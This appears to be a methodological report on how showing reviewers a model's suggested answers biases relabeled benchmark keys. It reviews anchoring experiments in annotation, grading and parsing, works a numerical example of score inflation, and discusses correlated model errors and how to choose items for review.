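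Most of the error occurred regardless of who was said to have given the suggested grade. Teachers who thought that a colleague had given the harsh grade were still off by 1.4 points on average, even though they could have worked out the right grade by counting the correct answers. Anchoring on the 5 would explain this, but there are other possible explanations, because no group graded the exercise without seeing a suggested grade. Some teachers may have had their own reasons for departing from the count. Several wrote in their comments that they take illness or family circumstances into account, and a teacher who dislikes giving a 2 might have given a 4 without seeing any suggestion.

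If anchoring does account for much of that error, hiding the model's role would not solve most of the problem, because the students in Berzak and colleagues' study moved towards labels without knowing where they came from.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the harsh result mainly to how competent the teachers thought the algorithm was. I would not put much weight on this explanation in planning a review, because the teachers answered the questions about competence after grading and rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in both versions.

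 That explanation remains tentative.

### Studies that found little or no harm

Some experiments with trained annotators found that suggestions saved time with no visible drawback. In the most careful of these, *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023), four annotators marked the grammar of Czech sentences by linking each word to the word it depends on and naming the relation. For each text, two annotators corrected a parser's output and the other two started from scratch. The pairs swapped roles between texts, and nobody saw the same text twice. The people who had written the guidelines then compared all four versions and settled the disagreements to produce the reference answers.

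With no other aids, annotators linked 96.5% of words correctly whether or not they started from the parser's output. When the relation name also had to be correct, they scored 95.0% with the parser and 94.5% without it. Working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. The reference answers are somewhat trustworthy because two of the four versions were made without the parser. If both assisted annotators accepted a parser error, the others would normally have disagreed with them.

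This is good evidence that suggestions did not lower overall accuracy much, but weaker evidence that annotators resisted wrong suggestions, which Mikulová and colleagues did not count separately. The parser had been right on about 91% of words in similar text, so its errors affected only a small part of the total. Each accuracy figure is uncertain by about half a percentage point, so a one-point loss could easily go unnoticed, though it would equal roughly a tenth of the parser's errors. The assisted annotators may also have kept more of the parser's mistakes while making fewer of their own. They agreed with each other more closely than the unassisted annotators did, which Mikulová and colleagues attribute to the parser's influence.

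Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, compared three ways of marking names, dates, places and other identifying details in Australian pathology reports. Two annotators with postgraduate medical qualifications handled 700 reports each way:

| Method | Total time | Average match with the final labels |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator marks, the other reviews | 37.4 hours | 0.978 |
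| Both mark independently, then discuss | 55.2 hours | 0.966 |
| Both correct a program's marks, then discuss | 27.8 hours | 0.971 |

Correcting the program's marks took half as long as marking independently, and the small difference in quality between those two methods was not statistically significant. The annotators added many details that the program had missed. The final labels contained about 18 identifying details per report under all three methods, so there is no sign in this study of the lost initiative that Levy and colleagues saw. But the task was much simpler, and annotators knew that every name and date had to be removed.

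The quality scores can't reveal anchoring, because the same two annotators produced the final labels they were scored against. If both accepted a wrong mark from the program, it became part of the standard and didn't lower their scores. The same problem inflates the score for the method in which one annotator reviewed the other's work. The reviewer's version matched the final labels almost perfectly, at 0.9999, which is unsurprising because she had seen her colleague's marks and helped decide the final labels.

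Lingren and colleagues (2014) tested dictionary-based suggestions on a related task, marking diseases and symptoms in clinical trial announcements. Jonnagaddala and colleagues report that the suggestions saved significant time. That is a reason to use them, but reviewers can save time by accepting bad suggestions as well as good ones, so the time saved doesn't show that they resisted anchoring.

Levy and colleagues complain that earlier studies of pre-annotation generally had two to four annotators and measured overall agreement, without examining when people accepted wrong suggestions. The same criticism applies to the Czech and Australian studies, which also used ordinary material and mostly correct suggestions. The model may be wrong much more often on flagged items, so anchoring too weak to affect accuracy across a whole corpus could still change many keys.

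### Which kind of expertise helps

Expertise helps most when the reviewer knows the particular thing that makes the suggestion wrong. A rotation in breast imaging seems to have protected residents against misleading estimates about breast images, and very experienced readers recognized that features the AI had marked as aneurysms were harmless. But in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, people accepted most of the figures that broke a rule they had not mastered.

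General ability and qualifications are less reliable guides. Levy and colleagues found no correlation between clinicians' earlier performance on the task and their misplaced trust in the software. In Goulas and colleagues' study, the algorithm's harsh grade had a clear extra effect on teachers with a master's degree or doctorate, but no detectable extra effect on teachers with only a bachelor's degree. The difference between these groups is uncertain, but it does not support the idea that more education makes people better at overruling a machine. Years of teaching made no significant difference either.

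Expertise may not help if nothing prompts the reviewer to use it. Participants in Levy and colleagues' study could find the correct label when they searched, but they searched less often when they expected the software to have found it already. The stronger a model's reputation in a field, the more likely a specialist is to assume that its answer needs no independent check. She may then overlook an error she would have caught by working the problem herself.

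When a professor who studies superconductors reviews a cosmology question for a physics benchmark, she may be in much the same position as an early-stage resident. Organizers would probably gain more from assigning each question to someone who works on its topic than from recruiting more senior reviewers, though nobody has tested this on benchmark questions.

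## How accepted suggestions raise the model's score

Each time a reviewer accepts a wrong suggestion, the new key matches the model's mistake, and the model gains a point for a wrong answer. Counting these points directly would take a perfect set of keys, which rarely exists. Berzak and colleagues avoided the need for one in their study of grammar labels by using two parsers. If reviewing a parser's output had no effect on its score, two equally good parsers would get the same score on every set of keys.

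### Two parsers and three sets of keys

The team took 360 sentences (6,979 words) from essays by learners of English. A full set of labels gives each word's part of speech, the word it depends on, and its relation to that word. In "She reads long books", for example, "books" depends on "reads" as its object. The main measure of a parser's accuracy is the labeled attachment score, the percentage of words that the parser attaches to the same word, with the same relation, as the answer key does.

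For every sentence, the team randomly divided five jobs among the five students. One student labeled the sentence from scratch, and another reviewed that work. A third reviewed the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth reviewed the output of a parser called RBG. The fifth did no labeling and judged the results later. This produced three sets of keys for the same sentences, and the team scored both parsers on all three:

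| Source of the keys | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A student's labels, reviewed | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo's output, reviewed | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG's output, reviewed | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The two parsers, Turbo and RBG, score almost the same on answer keys that started from a person's labels. On keys made from one parser's output, that parser scores higher than the other, Turbo by 4.30 points and RBG by 3.45. All the keys cover the same sentences, so neither easier text nor one parser being better overall can explain the reversal.

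The table also shows how much of the gain is specific to one parser and how much both parsers share. Turbo scores 6.87 points higher on its own keys than on the human-based ones. It also scores 2.13 points higher on RBG's keys, although the students who made those keys never saw Turbo's output. RBG gains 5.82 points on its own keys and 2.81 on Turbo's. On average, a parser gains 6.35 points on its own keys and 2.47 on the other parser's, so 3.88 points of the gain are specific to the parser whose output the students reviewed.

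The specific gain distorts comparisons between parsers. The shared gain raises both parsers' scores above what they would get on human-based keys, and comparing the two parsers would not reveal it. Together, the two gains removed about a third of each parser's apparent errors.

Inexperience is an unlikely explanation. The students had trained for two months, and each had then labeled about 800 sentences and reviewed about as many. To stop them from approving labels passively, Berzak and colleagues also made them delete a mark at the end of each word's line to approve its labels. The parsers' advantage still appeared, and it did so again when the team repeated the experiment on corrected versions of the learners' sentences.

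### Which keys were better

A higher score on parser-based keys wouldn't be a problem if those keys were more accurate. They could be, since a parser doesn't get tired and some of the human-based keys must contain slips. To check, Berzak and colleagues had the fifth student rank the competing labels wherever the three sets of keys disagreed. The labels appeared in random order, with their sources hidden.

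These judges preferred the human-based labels over the labels from Turbo's output in 62% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the type of label, and over those from RBG's output in 57% to 61%. Only the preference over RBG's part-of-speech tags was small enough to be due to chance.

The judges preferred the human-based label much more often, 74% to 85% of the time, where a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser had proposed. Where both parsers had proposed the same label, the judges were almost evenly split on parts of speech and relations, and preferred the human-based link 58% of the time. So most of the approved labels that came from only one parser seem to have been mistakes, while labels that both parsers proposed were nearly as good as the students' own. Berzak and colleagues suggest that people could save time by reviewing the labels on which several parsers agree and labeling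 the rest from scratch.

The comparison of quality is not entirely fair, because two students worked on each human-based label and only one reviewed each parser's output. The extra check may explain some of the judges' preference, but it can't explain the specific gain, since the number of reviewers was the same for every parser. The judges may also have favored the group's own conventions, because they had attended the same weekly meetings as the people whose work they were judging. But the students who reviewed the parsers' output knew those conventions too, so this would matter only if the parsers had influenced them to depart from the conventions.

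### The opposite result from the Penn Treebank

An earlier experiment had come out in favor of starting with a machine. The Penn Treebank is a collection of more than 4.5 million words of American English with grammatical labels, and for decades researchers used it to test parsers. At the start of the project, Marcus (1993), in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, compared tagging parts of speech by hand with correcting a program's tags. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics did both:

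| Measure | Tagging by hand | Correcting the program |
|---|---|---|
| Time per 1,000 words | 44 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Disagreement between annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Disagreement with the reference tags | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Correcting machine labels was faster, more consistent and apparently more accurate than labeling from scratch. Berzak and colleagues credit this experiment with introducing the case for machine-first annotation. Projects in German, French, Arabic and other languages later adopted the method.

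The time saving is large enough to be convincing, but the design favored correction. Every annotator tagged four texts by hand first and then corrected four others, so any improvement with practice would have made correction look better. They had also trained for 15 hours on correcting but only six on tagging by hand.

The reference tags are a more serious problem. The texts came from the Brown Corpus, an older collection that was already tagged. The team converted the old tags to its new scheme and carefully corrected them by hand. The program had also learned from the Brown Corpus, so its tags and the reference tags had a common origin. Nobody knows how often a mistake or an odd convention in the old tags survived the correction, but where one did, an annotator who left the program's tag alone would match the reference, and one who worked independently might not.

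The lower disagreement between annotators is even weaker evidence of quality, because they all started from the same tags.

The two experiments also compared correction with different alternatives. In the Penn Treebank experiment, nobody checked the hand-tagged texts before scoring, whereas Berzak and colleagues had a second student review the labels made from scratch. Both results could therefore be right, because a program may prevent more slips than it introduces when the alternative is one person working alone, but do worse than a person whose labels are reviewed by someone else. Even so, the Penn Treebank result is a poor guide to relabeling, because much of the program's help was with routine words.

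### Keys for questions of interpretation

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found a much larger effect with language models. They used 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic. Five crowdworkers read each quote and ticked any of 20 labels that applied, such as "Family & Friends" if the speaker mentioned relatives as a factor in a health decision. A label entered the answer key if at least three of the five chose it.

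One group worked without suggestions. Three others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 in different forms:

- a line below the quote that began "Suggested tags:"
- the same line, beginning "Suggested tags from AI:"
- labels already highlighted on the form

Each person took part in only one of these conditions. The majority vote included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed for a quote when people saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they did. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not noticeably reduce their influence.

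Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same GPT-4 answers against the different keys. GPT-4's average F1 score across the 20 labels was 0.47 against the keys from people working alone, and 0.79 against the keys from people who had seen its suggestions as a line of text. When the team repeated the experiment with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

The majority vote gave little protection against anchoring because all five people had seen the same suggestions. They unanimously chose 38% of GPT-4's labels in the condition with highlighted labels, compared with 8% without suggestions.

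The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about New Yorkers. Working alone, the crowdworkers found four quotes in which a speaker had based a health decision on data, making this the rarest of the three internal motivations on the list. With GPT-4's suggestions, they found 19, and this motivation tied for second. A health department using the labels to decide how to talk about vaccines might draw different conclusions from the two sets.

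Relabeling a benchmark won't necessarily produce the same rise, because this task was subjective and many quotes had several defensible sets of labels. Crowdworkers who tried the task beforehand reached only low to moderate agreement. Accepting a suggestion on such a task isn't always an error, and someone scanning 20 boxes may have overlooked a label that fitted well. The keys from people working alone are a baseline for measuring the suggestions' influence, but they aren't ground truth, so some of the 0.32 rise in GPT-4's score may reflect better labels.

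The annotators were also crowdworkers with no special knowledge of the neighborhoods or public health. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that specialists might resist the suggestions more. The trained students in the parsing experiment worked from detailed guidelines, and the parsers' scores rose by about six points out of 100. That increase is probably a better guide to the effect in a careful review of factual questions, though the students were labeling grammar and the suggestions came from parsers of a decade ago.

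### A worked example with 1,000 items

The effect on a benchmark depends on how often the model is wrong on flagged items and how often reviewers accept those wrong answers. Suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 items, each with one correct answer, and that 60 of its keys are wrong. A model answers 880 items correctly, so its true accuracy is 88%. Its answers compare with the keys as follows:

| Model's answer | Key is right | Key is wrong | Total |
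|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 832 | 48 | 880 |
| Wrong, same as the key | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, different from the key | 108 | 10 | 118 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The model's answers match the key on 834 items (832 + 2), so its initial score is 83.4%. The organizers flag the other 166 items and show reviewers the model's answers as suggested labels. The suggestions are right on 48 of these items and wrong on 118.

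Let u be the undercorrection rate, the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers accept. If they accept all 48 right suggestions, then:

New score = (834 + 48 + 118u) / 1,000

The model keeps its 834 points and gains 48 for correct answers that the original keys marked wrong. It also gains one point for each of the 118u wrong suggestions that reviewers accept. After the review, 2 + 118u keys are wrong, because the two wrong keys that matched the model's answers were not reviewed. The last column of the table below shows a rival model that is also 88% accurate but makes its errors independently.

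| Wrong suggestions accepted (u) | Wrong keys | Model's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 60 | 83.4% | 82.7% |
| 0% | 2 | 88.2% | 87.8% |
| 5% | about 8 | 88.8% | 87.3% |
| 30% | about 37 | 91.7% | 84.7% |
| 100% | 120 | 100% | 77.4% |

With perfect reviewers, the model's score rises by 4.8 points and ends close to its true accuracy, so a large rise after relabeling doesn't prove bias. At u = 5%, the model scores 0.8 points above its true accuracy, which would matter only in a close comparison.

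At u = 30%, the review still reduces the number of wrong keys from 60 to about 37, so anyone who checked a random sample of the new keys would correctly report an improvement. But all 37 agree with the model, so they inflate its score. Wrong keys had put the score 4.6 points below the model's true accuracy before the review, and they now put it 3.7 points above, a total rise of 8.3 points.

A rate of 30% is plausible for some reviews, since the crowdworkers who checked company emissions accepted about a third of the planted errors. If most of a model's mistakes are the harder, rule-breaking kind, the rate could reach about 64%. The example would then end with about 78 wrong keys, more than it started with, and the model would score 95.8%. Relabeling adds more errors than it removes if reviewers accept more than about 49% of the wrong suggestions.

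### What the example assumes

The formula does not account for reviewers rejecting right suggestions. If they rejected 10% of the 48 right ones, about five more keys would be wrong, and the model would lose about five points it deserved, or half a percentage point. Overcorrection can therefore hide some of the inflation in the score while making the keys worse.

The example also assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong suggestion always finds the right answer. That is optimistic for the ten items where the model and the key give different wrong answers, because the reviewer might keep the old key. If reviewers always did that, about 44 keys would be wrong at u = 30% instead of 37. The model's score would not change, because it earns no point on these items when the reviewer rejects its suggestion.

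Reviewers in the example never remove an ambiguous question or accept two answers to it, and nobody reviews the 834 items on which the model agrees with the key. The model also gains a point under the formula for every wrong suggestion that a reviewer accepts, even if she would have reached the same answer without seeing the suggestion.

The rival's scores depend on a stronger assumption, that its errors are independent of the model's. The rival is then just as likely to be right on an item that the model gets wrong as on any other item. At u = 30%, the rival correctly answers about 33 of the 37 items that have wrong keys, but gets no credit for them. The 84.7% score also depends on the rival never matching a wrong key by chance. If every item had four options and the rival's mistakes fell evenly among the three wrong ones, chance matches would add about 0.15 points.

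Under these assumptions, the review widens the gap between two equally accurate models from 0.7 points to 7.0. The original 60 wrong keys distorted both scores more but hardly affected the comparison. A more accurate rival could also fall behind. With a true accuracy of 92% and independent errors, it would lead by 86.5% to 83.4% before the review and trail by 88.6% to 91.7% afterwards. It would need a true accuracy of about 95% to draw level after the review.

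### How shared errors narrow the gap

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to a large set of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies.

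Newer models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

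Shared errors help the rival in two ways. It answers fewer of the items with wrong keys correctly, so it has fewer right answers to lose credit for. And when it makes the same mistake as the suggesting model, it gets an unearned point too. Let W be the number of wrong keys after the review, all of which match the suggesting model. Let r be the share of those items that the rival answers correctly, and s the share on which it gives the same wrong answer as the model. If both models have a true accuracy of 88%:

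- Model's score = (880 + W) / 1,000
- Rival's score = (880 − rW + sW) / 1,000
- Gap between them = (1 + r − s)W / 1,000

With independent errors, r is 0.88 and s is close to zero, so each wrong key adds nearly two items to the gap. If the rival made exactly the same mistakes as the model, r would be 0 and s would be 1. Both scores would then be inflated by the same amount, so the gap would vanish and comparing the scores would not reveal the inflation.

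The correlation of 0.56 from Hossain and colleagues and the 60% from Kim and colleagues give a rough estimate between these extremes. If two models each have 88% accuracy, a correlation of 0.56 means that the rival is also wrong on about 61% of the items the suggesting model gets wrong. It gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those. That makes r about 0.39 and s about 0.37, so the rival loses about as many points as it gains. At u = 30%, it scores 87.9%, almost its true accuracy. The gap shrinks from 7.0 points to 3.8, and nearly all of what remains is the suggesting model's unearned points.

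With the same correlation and the same 60%, the rival model, whose true accuracy is 92%, would score 91.2%. This is still half a point below the score of the model whose true accuracy is four points lower.

These figures combine results from different models and tasks, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the size of any particular gap. A second experiment by Kim and colleagues partly supports them. The team replaced the answer keys with one model's answers, as would happen in a relabeling if reviewers accepted every suggestion. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one supplying the answers, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones. An equally accurate rival should therefore score close to its true accuracy, as it does in the calculation.

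The rate of shared errors can also vary greatly between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, including a set of graduate-level science questions. Among the questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, it measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. On the science questions, this share ranged from about 2% to 47% across the example pairs. The rough calculation above corresponds to about 27% on this measure. A relabeling can therefore lower the score of one rival and raise that of another, even if the two are equally accurate.

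The two parsers had more in common than the models in this calculation. On average, a parser gained 2.47 points on keys made from the other's output, about two-fifths of its gain on keys made from its own. That may be because the team had trained both on the same collection of labeled web text. Something similar may be true of the language models in the New York study, since Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (F1 of 0.62) better than either model's matched those of people working alone. Schroeder and colleagues scored each model only against keys that its own suggestions had influenced, so their results don't show how much Llama would have gained from GPT-4's suggestions.

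Some errors that models appear to share are actually errors in the answer key. If two models both give the right answer and the key is wrong, they appear to have made the same mistake. In the example, the 60 wrong keys alone would give two models with 88% accuracy and independent errors an apparent error correlation of about 0.31 before the review. An organizer who measured shared errors on the unrepaired benchmark would therefore overestimate how much those errors protect rival models.

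Wrong answer keys seem to explain only part of the published correlations. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the keys as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%. Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of their labels, which raised the average correlation among ten smaller judges only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges were right just 63% of the time, so the reversed labels added relatively little to their existing errors. For models that are right more than 90% of the time, a few wrong keys could account for a much larger share of the apparent errors, and the correlation of 0.56 may be somewhat too high.

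## Choosing which items go to review

In the 1,000-item example, reviewers saw only the items on which the model and the key disagreed. This selection is itself a hint, because a reviewer who knows about it expects to find wrong keys even if the organizers hide the model's answer. Hiding the key as well doesn't remove the hint, since she may assume that an obvious answer is the disputed key and look for a less obvious one.

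### How expectations change decisions

Signal detection theory, a standard way of describing decisions made on uncertain evidence, gives a rough idea of the effect. For each item, the reviewer judges how strongly the evidence suggests that the key is wrong. This evidence usually seems stronger for wrong keys than for right ones, but the ranges overlap, so she needs a threshold above which she will change the key. To make as few mistakes as possible, she should set the threshold according to how many wrong keys she expects.

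Suppose that the impressions follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, one centered on 0 for right keys and the other on 2 for wrong keys. If she expects a share p of the keys to be wrong, her best threshold is:

Threshold = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p) / p)

| Share of wrong keys she expects | Threshold | Right keys she changes | Wrong keys she misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2.38 | 1% | 65% |
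| 30% | 1.42 | 8% | 28% |
| 80% | 0.31 | 38% | 5% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling right keys from wrong ones in every row, and only her expectation differs.

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide to running machine-learning projects, Ng (2022) imagines a test set in which wrong labels explain 6% of a classifier's apparent errors when it is 90% accurate and 30% when it is 98% accurate.

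Reviewers rarely know what share of the flagged keys is wrong. On 100 flagged items with 30 wrong keys, a reviewer who correctly expected 30% to be wrong would make about 14 mistakes, while one who expected 80% would make about 28, nearly all of them right keys that she changed. False alarms can lead a reviewer to expect too few wrong keys. If she found only three in her first 50 items, she might come to expect 6% and make about 20 mistakes on the same 100 items, nearly all of them wrong keys that she left alone.

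Real reviewers may not adjust like this. In *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, Roegiest and Cormack (2016) had people judge whether documents were relevant, and varied the other documents in the set. People judged the same documents relevant more often (0.54 against 0.42) when the rest of the set came from random or uncertainty sampling than when it came from sampling for relevance. If seeing many likely relevant documents had made people expect more of them, the result should have been the reverse. Perhaps clearly relevant documents made borderline ones look weak by comparison. A reviewer who has just seen several obvious errors might likewise let a subtle one pass.

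In the emissions experiment, starting with three wrong figures had no detectable effect on later decisions. Organizers therefore can't assume they know which way reviewing only flagged items will bias their reviewers, or correct for that bias afterwards.

### Mixing in unflagged items

The remedy is to draw some unflagged items at random, shuffle them with the flagged ones, and hide which are which. Reviewers can know the set is mixed, but they shouldn't be able to tell whether a particular item was flagged.

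Mixing unflagged items with flagged ones works only if reviewers can't tell which are which. If the screen shows both the answer key and the model's answer, reviewers can tell immediately, because the two match on every unflagged item. The organizers therefore have to hide at least one of them. Item numbers, file names and the order of the items can also reveal which items were flagged.

Mixing can also make reviewers miss more errors, because it hides which items were flagged, and the flag is useful evidence. Suppose the organizers add 100 unflagged items, all with correct keys, to the 100 flagged ones. The share of wrong keys falls from 30% to 15%. In the calculation above, a reviewer who correctly guessed the new share would miss 45% of the wrong keys instead of 28%.

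The trade is still worth making if the new keys will be used to score models. If a reviewer changes a key partly because a model flagged it, that model then gets credit for matching a key its own flag helped change. A second reviewer can catch some of the missed errors.

The unflagged sample also shows how much the flagging missed. If a share r of the unflagged keys are wrong, the chance that 100 randomly drawn items contain no wrong key is (1 − r)^100. At r = 3%, that chance is just under 5%. So if reviewers find no wrong key among the 100, they can be 95% confident that r is below about 3%. When reviewers find no wrong keys, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items, so 300 items would lower it to about 1%. If they find one wrong key among 100, the limit is 4.7%.

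The organizers have to decide how many unflagged items to review before the review starts, and count every one. The limit no longer holds if they find an error in the first 100, draw another 100, and report only the second batch.

### Items the model got right

Ng advises teams that correct a test set to consider checking the items their system got right as well as those it missed, because the system and the label can both be wrong. He says teams often skip the items the system got right because there are so many more of them. A classifier that is 98% accurate on 1,000 items misses only 20, which leaves another 980 to check. He considers the bias from checking only the misses acceptable for a team that just wants to build a product, but not for a research paper or an unbiased measure of accuracy.

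The exception for products seems too generous if the team will use the corrected set to choose between models. Ng himself says such a set is meant to help developers tell whether one algorithm is better than another, and a correction that only one model can benefit from undermines that comparison.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) shows the size of the problem in image benchmarks whose builders kept only the pictures that classifiers got wrong. One such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, takes about half its images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Annotators for a separate project, ReImageNet, had drawn boxes around every noticeable object in ImageNet's validation images. Guo used those annotations to rescore 103 classifiers on 4,767 images.

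The best classifier gained credit for 26% of its original errors, because annotators had found the object it named. It also lost credit for 13% of its original successes, because the object it named wasn't there. Its score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. At those rates, reviewing only its errors would have raised the score by about 9 points, but reviewing its successes as well removed about 8 of those points.

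This is probably an extreme case. About a third of the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard have no correct label, and classifiers trained on ImageNet may have learned some of its labeling mistakes. But even the most careful review of the flagged items would not have revealed that most of the rise was unearned.

### Flagged and unflagged items in a text audit

Land compared flagged with unflagged items across seven benchmarks, using item response theory to choose what to flag. Researchers developed this method to measure human ability. From a table of who answered which question correctly, it estimates how able each test-taker is and how each question behaves. Here the test-takers were 114 AI models. The probability that a model of ability θ matches the key is:

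P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In this formula, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The chance of matching the key is close to c for a very weak model and close to d for a very strong one. On an ordinary item, d is near 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often than weaker ones. Land therefore fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the item if the fit was better with d at 0.

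This flagged 874 of 19,164 items, and 81% of them were mislabeled or subjective (more than one answer was defensible), compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Both percentages come from the verdicts of GPT-5.4, which classified each item after seeing the benchmark's label and up to three strong models' arguments on each side. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models on the panel. Removing it barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but it may share mistakes with the remaining models.

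People checked every item that scored above a set cutoff, except for a group of expert-written science questions. All of the several hundred items they checked were flagged, so the check can't confirm the 3% figure. The reviewers could see the benchmark's label, and Land doesn't say whether they judged each item before seeing GPT-5.4's judgment. They found that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed the benchmark's label on subjective items. If it did the same on unflagged items, 3% is too low.

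Even a 3% rate produces many flawed items in a large pool. If GPT-5.4's verdicts are right, about 710 of the flagged items and about 550 of the unflagged items are flawed, so reviewing only the flagged items would miss roughly two-fifths of the flawed ones. The comparison also excludes more than 1,600 items on which every model matched the key, so it would miss any wrong answer shared by the key and all the models.

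A flag doesn't establish that the model's answer is right. In one flagged question, two neighbors each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The key is 150, but the correct answer, 240, isn't among the options. The method also flagged six of the expert-written science questions, whose keys Land assumed to be correct. On these six, weaker models seemed to guess while stronger ones agreed on a plausible wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as a wrong key. Land therefore treats flagged items as a queue for review, not as corrections.

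Teams with only a few models have little reason to fit these curves. When the curves were fitted with all 114 models, GPT-5.4 confirmed 98 of the 100 most suspicious items as mislabeled, after setting subjective ones aside. With seven models, the figure fell to 71%, and counting how many models disagreed with the key did slightly better, at 75%.

### Errors that the judges missed

For ImageNet, human labels make it possible to see what different flagging rules catch. Guo compared flagged images with the whole set, in which ReImageNet's annotators found 11.1% of labels wrong. Subtracting the flagged images from the total gives the rates for the rest:

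| Rule for flagging an image | Images flagged | Wrong labels among flagged | Wrong labels among unflagged | Share of all wrong labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier missed it | 11,518 | 28% | about 6% | about 59% |
| All 66 classifiers missed it | 1,833 | 61% | about 9% | about 21% |

The stricter rule wastes less of the reviewers' time but misses about four-fifths of the wrong labels. The annotators labeled the images from scratch rather than choosing from a list of model-proposed classes, although Guo cites ReImageNet as an example of relabeling with some help from multimodal models.

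Flagging can fail almost completely on a different set of images. ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 photographs that an older classifier got wrong. Guo asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge the labels of 600 of them, and flagged a label only when both models rejected it. This flagged 4.0% of the labels. A volunteer then checked 200 of the same photographs, reached a decision on 140, and found 14 wrong labels, of which the two models had flagged one.

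The volunteer saw each photograph with the benchmark's label and a dictionary definition, but no model output. Guo calls the volunteer's labels blind, though seeing the benchmark's label may still have pulled the volunteer towards accepting it. Guo had also mixed in 30 other images with known answers, a number fixed before the labeling began. Of the images the volunteer reached a decision on, they rejected none of the right labels but accepted 4 of the 14 wrong ones. This is a hint of such a pull, although difficult images could produce the same pattern.

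Adjusting for those misses raises the estimate for ImageNet-A from 10% to 14%. The same adjustment raises the upper limit on the error rate estimated from a sample of unflagged items. If reviewers catch only 10 of every 14 wrong keys, finding none among 100 items puts the true rate below about 4% instead of 3%.

The judges' miss rate is only a rough estimate, because it is based on 14 errors found by one volunteer, who couldn't decide on 60 of the 200 photographs. Even so, the judges had done much better in earlier tests, catching 68% of the wrong labels among ImageNet images chosen because classifiers failed on them, and 47% among random images. Testing a flagging method on suspicious items can therefore make it look much better than it will be on other items.

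### Flagged-only, mixed and full review

The extra cost of mixing depends on how many items the organizers have flagged. The table assumes ten minutes per item and one reviewer:

| Type of review | Ng's example (20 of 1,000 flagged) | Land's audit (874 of 19,164 flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged items only | 3 hours | 146 hours |
| Flagged items and 100 unflagged | 20 hours | 162 hours |
| Every item | 167 hours | 3,194 hours |

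In a large audit, adding 100 unflagged items increases the reviewing work by only about a tenth and gives an upper limit on the errors that remain. It does much less to change what reviewers expect. Adding 100 to Land's 874 items would lower the share of flawed items only from 81% to about 73%. Getting the share below half would take about 580 unflagged items and about two-thirds more work. When few items are flagged, adding 100 unflagged ones both limits the remaining errors and changes what reviewers expect, but reviewers spend most of their time on keys that are probably right.

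Full review is the only option that gives every model the same chance to gain or lose points, and it makes sense for a benchmark of a few hundred items. It isn't necessarily the most accurate option, because wrong keys make up the smallest share of the reviewed items when reviewers see everything. In the calculation above, a reviewer who expects 6% of the keys to be wrong misses 65% of the wrong ones. A full review therefore needs reviewers who work out each answer instead of just looking for errors.

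A mixed review is the sensible choice for most large benchmarks, provided the organizers decide beforehand what to do if the unflagged sample contains wrong keys. For example, they could agree that if more than two of the 100 sampled keys are wrong, they will loosen the flagging rule and review the newly flagged items too.

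## Deciding what reviewers see and when

After choosing the items, the organizers have to decide what the reviewer sees. They can show only the question, or add the key, the suggested label, the model's reasons, or an answer already filled in. Each addition saves the reviewer some work but gives her something else to anchor on. Statistical offices tested some of these options decades before language models.

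### Death certificates and census forms

Coders at the US National Center for Health Statistics assigned a code to every medical condition on almost two million death certificates a year. From 1970, two more coders usually coded a tenth of each batch without seeing the first coder's work, and a computer compared the three versions. For the 1973 records, the center saved time by having a second coder look over the first one's codes and change any that seemed wrong.

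Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, compared the two methods on the same 8,973 certificates, which three coders had already coded independently. Three more people then coded each certificate. The first, a dependent verifier, could see the original coder's work. The second, an expert, could see the work of the original coder and one other. The third, also an expert, saw nobody's codes. Harris and French removed this last expert's apparent mistakes and treated what remained as the best measure of the original coder's true error rate.

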